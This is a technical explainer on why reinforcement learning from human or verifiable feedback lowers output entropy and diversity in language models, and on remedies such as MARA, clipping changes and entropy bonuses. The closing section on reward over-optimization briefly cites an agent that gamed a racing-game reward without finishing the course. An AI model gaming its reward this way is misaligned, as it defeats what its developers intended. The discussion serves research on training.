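In RLHF, the training optimum can turn a mild majority preference into near-certainty. In the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point reward gap means that annotators prefer the higher-reward response only 73 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of giving that response by 2.7, which turns even odds into the same 73-to-27 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by 22,000, so a model that started from even odds would almost always give the higher-reward response.

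If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two responses keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, at any $\beta$. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues started with one right answer 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy, and the ratio was the same after training. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to bring out unusual right answers will get fewer wrong answers, but the unusual right answers won't become more likely relative to the common ones.

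When one response has the higher reward and the other has the higher reference probability, $\beta$ determines which one the policy favours. In one of the simulations, one response had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The formula gives them equal probabilities at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$. As predicted, the policy favoured the response with the higher reference probability at $\beta = 0.15$ and the one with the higher reward at $\beta = 0.10$.

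Adding a separate entropy bonus with weight $\eta$ makes the optimum proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{R(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$. The exponent on the reference probability is now below one, which brings the probabilities of equally rewarded answers closer together. In the three-answer example with $\beta = \eta = 0.1$, A and B move from 0.625 and 0.375 to about 0.56 and 0.44. But reward gaps act exponentially, so variety still disappears if both weights are small.

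Some researchers blame collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on reasoning training, argues that common methods collapse because they minimize the divergence of the policy from the target, which penalizes a policy only slightly for missing some of the target's peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds only if the policy is too simple to match the target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A flexible policy can match the whole target by minimizing the divergence in either direction. They also derived the optimal policy when the penalty is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ instead, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - R(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant. Under this penalty too, equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

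The word "designed" in the paper's title fits some settings better than others. The optimum collapses if rewards are graded and $\beta$ is small, or if the reference model already strongly prefers one right answer. It does not collapse if rewards are right-or-wrong and the reference model is varied.

### What right-or-wrong rewards require

Dymetman shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model as $\beta$ goes to zero. The filtered model is the distribution you get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong response. If the reference model is right with probability $A$, each right response is $1/A$ times as likely under the filtered model, whose KL divergence from the reference model is $-\ln A$.

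The filtered model differs little from the original. If a model solves a problem half the time, in long responses with a typical surprise of about 250 nats, filtering doubles the probability of every right response, which lowers that response's surprise by only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Token entropy barely changes unless right responses are much shorter or more predictable than wrong ones. But answer entropy falls to zero if the problem has only one right answer.

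So this objective explains the fall in answer entropy that Wu and colleagues measured after RLVR, but it gives little reason to expect the near-zero token entropy in Xu and colleagues' training run. Removing the KL penalty doesn't change this, because a varied policy and a collapsed one get the same expected reward if both are always right.

Dymetman explains the collapse by noting that the model being trained may be unable to represent the filtered model. Repeating one correct response is easy because the model only has to learn one token at each position, but keeping all correct responses in their original proportions requires coordinated choices across the whole text. At small $\beta$, any gain in accuracy outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training favours the policy that repeats one response.

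He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as right if the first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no direct access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. As $\beta$ fell, the entropy of the best policy dropped from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.01$ the policy produced 0, 0, 0 in 99.6 per cent of cases. The example shows that the mechanism can work, but its policy is deliberately restricted. A large language model conditions on all the preceding text and can match far more targets, and Dymetman calls the wider conclusion a qualitative prediction.

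### Why expected reward concentrates on few outcomes

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a limited policy. They consider a softmax policy with one logit for each outcome, trained by following the gradient of expected reward in very small steps. Each outcome's advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. They prove that

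$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j .$$

Each outcome's advantage counts in proportion to that outcome's current probability, so if two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more likely one gains probability faster.

In the three-answer example, the average reward at the start is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The logarithm of their ratio grows at a rate of $0.2 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.04$. Solving the equations for the whole path gives A 78 per cent and B 21 per cent when C has fallen to 1 per cent, and A 90 per cent and B about 10 per cent when C has fallen to 0.1 per cent. The shift towards A slows as C disappears, because the advantages of A and B shrink with it, but it never reverses, and A's share tends to 100 per cent.

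This is how training on plain expected reward can produce a policy that outputs only A, even when A and B earn the same reward. The collapse comes from the path the gradient takes, and it requires some outcomes to earn less than others. If every outcome earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the policy would not change, so the paper's remark that its argument holds for equal rewards is true only while wrong answers remain.

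Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse as independent of entropy regularization, but this goes further than their theorem, which covers only expected reward. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus works against the collapse, and the optimum under a KL penalty keeps B at 0.375. The theorem applies most directly to RLVR without a KL penalty.

One experiment used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both goals early on but ended up going to the first nearly every time. An entropy bonus over paths partly explains this preference, since choosing evenly among all 42 paths would lead to the first goal 83 per cent of the time. It doesn't explain why the policy almost stopped going to the second.

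Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, attribute the loss of entropy to sampling noise rather than to the objective. They show that an ideal update, the best new policy within a limited distance of the old one, multiplies the probability of every right response by the same factor, so the ratios among right responses never change. Real updates use a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise lowers entropy on average even if it has no preferred direction. If a 50–50 policy is equally likely to move to 60–40 or 40–60, the average probabilities stay the same, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, that entropy is expected to fall when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples. Entropy fell even when they gave every sample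 a reward of −1, although this penalizes common responses most often.

### Changing the rewards

If the optimum favours familiar answers, a developer can change the rewards so that it doesn't. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, starts by setting a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one the reference model finds most likely, the anchor $z$. Every other good response $y$ then gets the reward

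$$R(z) + \beta\left[\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right].$$

The extra reward exactly offsets the higher probability that the reference model gives the anchor, so all good responses have the same probability in the new optimum. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.05, and A and B each have half the probability.

In the clearest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of $\beta$ values collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often and still got the format right. In theory, the optimum under the ordinary penalty keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so something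 in the training process must have added to the collapse.

Results on realistic tasks were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests from real chats, using a reward model to score its responses, and tested it on creative prompts, sampling 10 responses to each. The base model and the GRPO model each gave about 4.0 distinct kinds of response per prompt, while the two versions of MARA gave 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. On a second reward model not used in training, the MARA versions scored 1.45 and 1.60, against 1.32 for GRPO. But a measure of diversity based on meaning was 0.22 for the base model and about 0.19 for every trained model, including those trained with MARA. In a drug-design task, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the differences were often within the variation between runs.

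MARA also equalizes probability across texts rather than meanings. If one answer has a hundred acceptable phrasings and another has only one, the first gets a hundred times as much total probability. The extra reward is largest for responses that are least likely under the reference model, so a strange response that passes the check by mistake gets a larger bonus than an ordinary good one.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. Under this inverse probability scaling, a rare right answer receives a larger reward than a common one, and the policy settles on probabilities proportional to the original rewards. In the example, these are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In practice, they estimate an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of sampled responses, and they set a lower limit on the estimate so that very rare outcomes don't receive enormous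 rewards.

They tested the method with Gemma-3 4B on problems that have several valid solutions, such as finding every causal graph that fits some observations. The percentages are the share of valid solutions that appeared in samples from the trained model.

| Task | GRPO (%) | With inverse probability scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

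These gains, on tasks where a program can check exactly whether two solutions are the same, are much larger than MARA's. The method needs such a check to count outcomes. It is also sensitive to its settings. The 43.9 per cent on causal graphs was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and lower limit, and the others ranged from 17.6 to 42.2 per cent.

Making probability proportional to reward is also a poor target if bad outputs receive any reward. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0.1, the third answer would keep almost 5 per cent of the probability however long training lasted. Under the KL-penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.1$, it would have about 0.003 per cent. A developer who wants a harmful output to be very rare has to give it zero reward or use another method.

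### Is a collapsed policy a flaw?

Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse is a defect to repair, based on reading the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior belief. Here the reference model is the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence and the optimum $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty reduces the policy's divergence from that posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

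This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Suppose a chatbot must never swear. A natural target gives every text with a swear word zero probability and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Developers could train a model towards this target, or leave the model unchanged and discard any output that contains a swear word. Korbak and colleagues also point out that maximizing reward without the KL term produces degenerate text, while methods that minimize a divergence without maximizing reward work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF works because of the KL term.

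They call collapse a flaw in the objective because it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. They argue that we wouldn't want the model to produce only one response, even if that response were the best. In a footnote, they concede that for translation or summarization a user may care only about the best output. But they note that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most likely output is often poor and can be worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

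A commenter on the forum version disagreed, arguing that in practice developers should often aim for a zero-entropy policy, because the optimal action is not random and a model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs. Staying close to web text seemed to the commenter more like a hack than a principle, and the commenter suggested that people who want variety should include it in the reward.

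For a single decision, the arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose a model's evidence makes one answer 70 per cent likely to be right and the only alternative 30 per cent. Always giving the first answer is right 70 per cent of the time. Choosing each answer as often as it is likely to be right is correct $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58 per cent, of the time, so the entropy of this second policy lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points.

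The more varied policy does better when it gets several attempts and a reliable check can identify a correct answer. Ten independent samples from the second policy include the right answer 99 per cent of the time, while ten copies of the first policy's answer are right only 70 per cent of the time. However, a model that remembered its earlier attempts could try the first answer, then the other, and succeed every time in two attempts without any randomness. The commenter made this point too, arguing that a later attempt should be rewarded for solving the problem given that the earlier ones failed. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly trains on groups of responses to the same prompt so that the group as a whole is both good and varied.

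Korbak and colleagues' point about uncertainty is harder to answer with a better reward. Repeated sampling reveals the 70–30 policy's uncertainty. The zero-entropy policy gives the same answer every time, so its uncertainty stays hidden unless it also states its confidence in words. The case for zero entropy therefore depends on whether trained models do so reliably, which is an empirical question.

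The Bayesian reading doesn't guarantee variety either. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL term with preserving a model's diversity during training, while GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to explain why diversity disappears. Both can be right at different values of $\beta$. In Bayesian terms, setting $\beta = 0.001$ means treating a reward gap of 0.1 as evidence strong enough to overturn prior odds of $10^{43}$ to one. No reward model trained on human judgements is that reliable, so a developer who takes the Bayesian view seriously should use a much larger $\beta$.

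Other participants in the forum thread distinguished between models by their purpose. One argued that a model that searches the web or talks to a person should take the best action at each step, because each step is a new situation. Another answered that this may be right for a decision-maker, but that a model meant to store human knowledge might have reason to stay close to what people have written. Participants agreed more about imperfect rewards. One defended the KL penalty because human feedback may never be good enough to train a model to tell the truth. The commenter who had argued for zero entropy also wanted to keep the penalty in practice, so that the policy would continue exploring and change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

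## How training lowers entropy, and at which stage

The optimal policy for a training objective only roughly predicts the policy that training produces. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about which stage of post-training lowers entropy the most.

### The mode-collapse debate

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares OpenAI's base model davinci with its instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal response every time, even at a temperature of 1, and many of its tokens had probabilities above 99 per cent. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 gave much more probability to 97.

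janus argued that this was more than a drop in temperature. Sampling at 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before it became varied. If janus rewrote part of a response and let the model continue, it often came back to nearly the same final sentence. The collapse also depended on the prompt, since the same model gave fairly even random numbers when it had to imitate a Python interpreter.

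The post originally blamed RLHF, but janus later added a correction because OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score.

In 2023 another researcher at Conjecture published a reply with tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't favour 97. On four prompts that called for a random number, the base model didn't consistently have the highest entropy. The reply concluded that there was no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from supervised fine-tuning, and suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF might even protect entropy. (As the formula for the KL-regularized optimum implies, this protection is weak if β is small.)

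The entropy of one number is a narrow test, however. A commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's, and pointed out that stories can vary at every token and still all end in a wedding party, as one RLHF model's stories did. The data used to fine-tune text-davinci-002 may also have mattered. According to OpenAI, the highly rated outputs in it came mostly from models that OpenAI had already trained further, and few if any came from base models. If RLHF had narrowed those models' outputs, fine-tuning could have passed the narrowing on to text-davinci-002. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this without a copy of the model from each stage.

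### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Most later studies examined one training method at a time. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity both among responses to the same prompt and across different prompts. Other researchers blamed DPO or supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the stages using 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2.

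Three lines of training start from the same base model. The Think line teaches the model to reason before it answers. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million responses from two teacher models, followed by DPO and RLVR. The Instruct line takes the fine-tuned Think model, fine-tunes it again on about 2.2 million examples that come from a wider range of sources and have no written-out reasoning, and then applies DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

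Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and code to stories and questions about values. The main measure of diversity was the average distance between the responses' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This is closer to the entropy of meanings than to token entropy, though it isn't an entropy. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

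| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct line's −38 comes from two rounds of fine-tuning. The first, which it shares with Think, cut diversity to 38 per cent of the base model's, and the second raised it to 62 per cent. The same method therefore moved diversity in opposite directions with different data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the narrow range of responses that two teacher models provide. DPO then removed far more diversity from the Instruct model than from Think, since Instruct still had diversity to lose. The initial drop makes it plausible that fine-tuning on other models' outputs was enough to narrow text-davinci-002.

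On a story-writing task, a measure of diversity in wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off the Think models' reasoning lowered accuracy on hard problems but didn't restore diversity.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers repeated the comparison using only correct responses. On an instruction-following benchmark, 83 per cent of the drop remained, so most of it was a narrowing among correct responses. The share that remained was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on one coding benchmark and less than 10 per cent on another, where nearly all the lost diversity came from programs that didn't work.

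Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity, despite RL-Zero's average of 93 per cent. That average includes tasks such as story-writing, for which most of the RL-Zero models received no relevant reward. These models were also much weaker, solving 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. On the same problems, the reinforcement learning stage lowered the Instruct model's diversity by 37 per cent of the base model's level.

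The Olmo study is stronger evidence that the data matter than that the number of teachers matters, because the two fine-tuning datasets also differ in subject and format, and nobody varied the teachers alone. But Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that the 32B version of Olmo 3 first showed lower entropy on its own text after supervised fine-tuning.

### Why reinforcement learning sharpens a policy

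Supervised fine-tuning lowers entropy when the examples are less varied than the model's own outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so the drop in entropy must come from how rewards change the probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this effect for a single update in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*.

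Suppose that at one position token $a$ has probability $\pi(a)$, and that an update changes its logit by a small amount $\Delta z(a)$. For a softmax policy, entropy changes at a rate of $-\pi(a)\left[\ln \pi(a) + H\right]$ as that logit rises. The average of $\ln \pi(a)$ is $-H$, so adding up the effects of all tokens gives a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\left[\ln \pi(a) + H\right]\Delta z(a) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, \Delta z(a)\big).$$

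In an idealized algorithm called natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage $A(a)$, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, A(a)\big).$$

Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. (In an ordinary policy gradient, each logit change is also multiplied by the token's probability, which alters the size of the effect.)

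A choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If only the common token earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The covariance is 0.22, and a step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers entropy by about 0.022 nats. If only the rare token earns the reward, the advantages are −0.2 and +0.8, the covariance is −0.22, and entropy rises by about 0.022 nats. As training continues in this second case, entropy peaks at 0.69 nats when the two tokens are equally likely, then falls towards zero as the rewarded token's probability approaches 1.

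| Token | Better than average | Worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) similarly divides updates into four regions, two that lower entropy and two that raise it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives the same account for whole responses, in which a policy becomes more peaked if the rewarded responses are its most likely ones and flatter if they are rare.

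When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout, followed the fall in entropy closely, and was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. Their explanation is that a pretrained model's confidence is often justified on problems it can solve, so its most likely responses tend to earn rewards. On this account, much of the early fall in entropy comes from reinforcing good choices the model already favored.

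Later evidence supports the formula. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), the formula predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of a model, with a median error of 13 per cent in the predicted size. It is still an approximation, because it assumes small steps and a separate logit for every token in every context. In a real network, an update for one context also changes the others.

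A very small group of tokens contributes most to the drop in entropy. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance term averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 per cent.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the role of rewards more directly by restricting which responses Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when the model learned only from responses that were average or better, and at 0.88 nats when it learned only from responses that were average or worse. This happens because the model samples likely tokens most often. Rewarding a sampled token takes probability from the tokens the model didn't sample, while penalizing it gives probability back to them. This may be why GRPO-N kept entropy high in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

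Reusing each batch of responses for more updates also lowered entropy. After training with GRPO, the model's entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose slightly, from 44.1 to 45.0 per cent, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74.4 to 71.3 per cent. Training on less varied problems tended to lower entropy further, although a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

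### How clipping raises or lowers entropy

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far each token's probability can move while the model learns from one batch. It computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. If the token has a positive advantage, GRPO stops raising its probability once the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$. If the advantage is negative, GRPO stops lowering the probability once the ratio drops below $1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$. Both $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ are commonly 0.2.

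The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. With an upper limit of 1.2, a good token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at about 0.012. The limit never restricts a good token that starts at 0.9, because it would stop at 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. The upper limit therefore mostly prevents rare good tokens from becoming common, which lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy by keeping training from pushing rare bad tokens all the way to zero.

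In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that the lower clipping limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it in simplified policies where one token dominates at each position. This assumption is reasonable for language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63 per cent of positions before training and at 86 per cent after 360 steps. To test the effect in a real network, the researchers copied a partly trained model and made the same update with different limits switched on. In that single update, the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005 nats and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0016 nats.

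The upper limit's effect is strong enough to lower entropy even when rewards are random, as happened in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with both settings at 0.2. With real rewards, removing the upper limit slowed the fall in entropy but didn't stop it, because training still suppressed wrong answers.

Many developers now raise the upper limit to 1.28, a change called "Clip-Higher" that comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this change alone raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54 nats. The developers of ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B had also raised the limit, which may explain why token entropy rose in these two models, the only exceptions in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

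### Why an entropy bonus often fails

The traditional remedy for falling entropy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus in the objective. Cui and colleagues tried four weights for the bonus. At 0.0001 and 0.001 it had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but accuracy was no better than without a bonus. A KL penalty towards the reference model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

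Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, blame the size of the vocabulary and the length of the responses. A robot in a simple simulated world may have ten possible actions, most of them harmless. A language model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which would make no sense at a given position, and the entropy bonus doesn't distinguish a plausible alternative from nonsense. It even favours nonsense, because moving a small amount of probability $\delta$ from a token at 0.9 to one at probability $q$ raises entropy by about $\delta \ln(0.9/q)$. The increase is $2.3\,\delta$ for a plausible alternative at 0.09 and $20.6\,\delta$ for a nonsense token at one in a billion. Training changes the probability of each nonsense token only slightly, but there are so many of them that the total can matter.

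The damage then compounds over the response. If a share $\epsilon$ of the probability at each step is on invalid tokens, the chance of writing $T$ tokens without choosing one is $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With 0.01 per cent on invalid tokens and a response of 4,000 tokens, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.9999^{4000} \approx 0.33 .$$

The same leak gives a 5 per cent chance of at least one invalid token in 500 tokens and a 56 per cent chance in 8,192. An invalid token doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, since the model may notice the error and recover, so these figures are closer to an upper bound on how often the leak causes a wrong answer.

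Experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fit this explanation. On mathematics problems, small bonuses improved accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus reduced it when the limit was 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a bonus with a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a limit of 32 tokens, and by 64 points, to about zero, with a limit of 512. The researchers proposed applying the bonus only among the model's most probable tokens, either the top two or the smallest set that covers 99 per cent of the probability. They found that this worked better than both the ordinary bonus and no bonus on mathematics, Countdown and preference training.

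Jin and colleagues adjusted the entropy bonus automatically, applying it only when entropy fell below a target and strengthening it for as long as entropy stayed below it. When they set the target to the model's starting entropy of 0.37 nats, entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target while accuracy continued to improve.

Cui and colleagues limit the update on the few tokens with the largest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method randomly selects tokens with very high covariance, amounting to 0.02 per cent of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps such tokens in the update but applies a penalty on them when the policy moves away from the one that generated the response.

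| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Other researchers had less success with these methods. In Jin and colleagues' runs, Clip-Cov only matched GRPO's average accuracy, though it solved more problems within 64 attempts (75.8 per cent compared with 71.3). Ignoring a small random selection of positive-advantage tokens, with no covariance calculation, gave about the same average accuracy. *What Broke & Why* recommends Clip-Cov over a general bonus but reports that it slows collapse but does not always prevent it. One run improved early and then failed as its responses became very short. In a 7B Clip-Cov run by Yu and colleagues, responses instead grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy on MATH500 dropped from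 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps.

### Does entropy predict performance?

Cui and colleagues found a striking regularity in runs without any entropy control. They trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics or code. On average, 73 per cent of the total fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the total gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy $R$ and policy entropy $H$ fitted the curve

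$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and dataset. Since $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls towards one. If entropy drops from 0.25 to 0.05 nats, for example, $e^H$ drops from 1.28 to 1.05, and the model has already made 82 per cent of the gain it would make by reaching zero. At zero entropy the curve ends at $R = b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on performance.

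When fitted to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three reinforcement learning algorithms followed nearly the same curve.

But the curve's good fit doesn't show that lowering entropy raises accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a curve with two free constants could link them even if neither affected the other. Entropy can also fall without a clear gain in accuracy. Random rewards lowered entropy in all three model families that Park and colleagues tested, but earlier researchers had found that they clearly improved accuracy only in Qwen models. The ceiling isn't a limit on the model itself either, since the 32B model scored 6.4 points more with KL-Cov than with GRPO while keeping much higher entropy. Cui and colleagues acknowledge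 that the curve may not be universal, and they saw no relationship between entropy and performance once they intervened on entropy.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern over a wider range when they trained one model with 19 combinations of methods and settings. Final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, but average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks ranged only from 42.2 to 45.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent before training. The two most accurate versions had entropies of 0.19 and 0.017 nats.

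To test whether entropy could rank methods, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with six methods, including EP-GRPO and GTPO, two more variants of GRPO. The last two columns show the share of MATH500 problems the 3B model solved within 64 attempts and how much of the base model's variety of correct solution strategies it kept.

| Method | Average accuracy, 3B (%) | Average accuracy, 7B (%) | Solved within 64 attempts, 3B (%) | Strategies kept, 3B (%) |
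|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.4 | 31.7 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 33.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 28.6 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 35.7 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 31.0 | 93.2 | 99.9 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 31.4 | 85.6 | 83.7 |

The methods ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy, and the accuracy ranking changed with model size. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3B with one of the lowest entropies. (Its 7B score comes from a checkpoint saved before the run failed.) GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its average accuracy was ordinary. The exact accuracy ranking isn't reliable, because Yu and colleagues ran each method only once and a single problem on one of the AIME competitions moves the average by two-thirds of a point. GTPO's result is harder to dismiss as noise, since its entropy was much lower than the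 others'.

The mismatch arises partly because policy entropy averages over successful and failed responses. In all 12 trained models, failed responses had higher token entropy. Suppose that successful responses average 0.2 nats and failed ones 0.4. If the success rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent, policy entropy falls from 0.32 to 0.24 even if neither kind of response becomes less varied. That fall is harmless, but the same fall within the successful responses could mean that the model has lost alternative solutions.

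Entropy may affect how many problems a model can solve in many attempts more than it affects the model's average accuracy. GTPO solved the fewest problems within 64 attempts at both model sizes and kept the fewest correct strategies. Park and colleagues trained a 3B model with 15 combinations of clipping limits. Runs with higher entropy tended to solve more problems within 32 attempts, but entropy had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that entropy correlated positively with success within 64 attempts on all five mathematics benchmarks (0.13 to 0.59), but negatively on coding and instruction following, which their training didn't cover.

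## Does entropy protect against a wrong reward?

One safety argument for keeping entropy high is that learned rewards contain errors, and a policy that spreads its probability over several actions should lose less when the reward is wrong.

The first premise is well supported. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an agent that learned to score highly in a racing game without completing the course. It also cites experiments in which a model's true performance began to fall once training had moved it too far from its reference model. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

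The second premise, that spreading probability over several actions helps, is plausible in some situations. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that a player who always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors is easy to beat. Similarly, if a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, a policy that always opens the left jar never finds a cookie in the right one. If an agent can keep trying but doesn't remember its earlier attempts, its best policy gives each option a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the option is correct. When the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8, the agent should open that jar two-thirds of the time, and it needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent with a memory needs only 1.2 on average, because it can open the left jar first and then, if necessary, the right.

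### The maximum-entropy theorem

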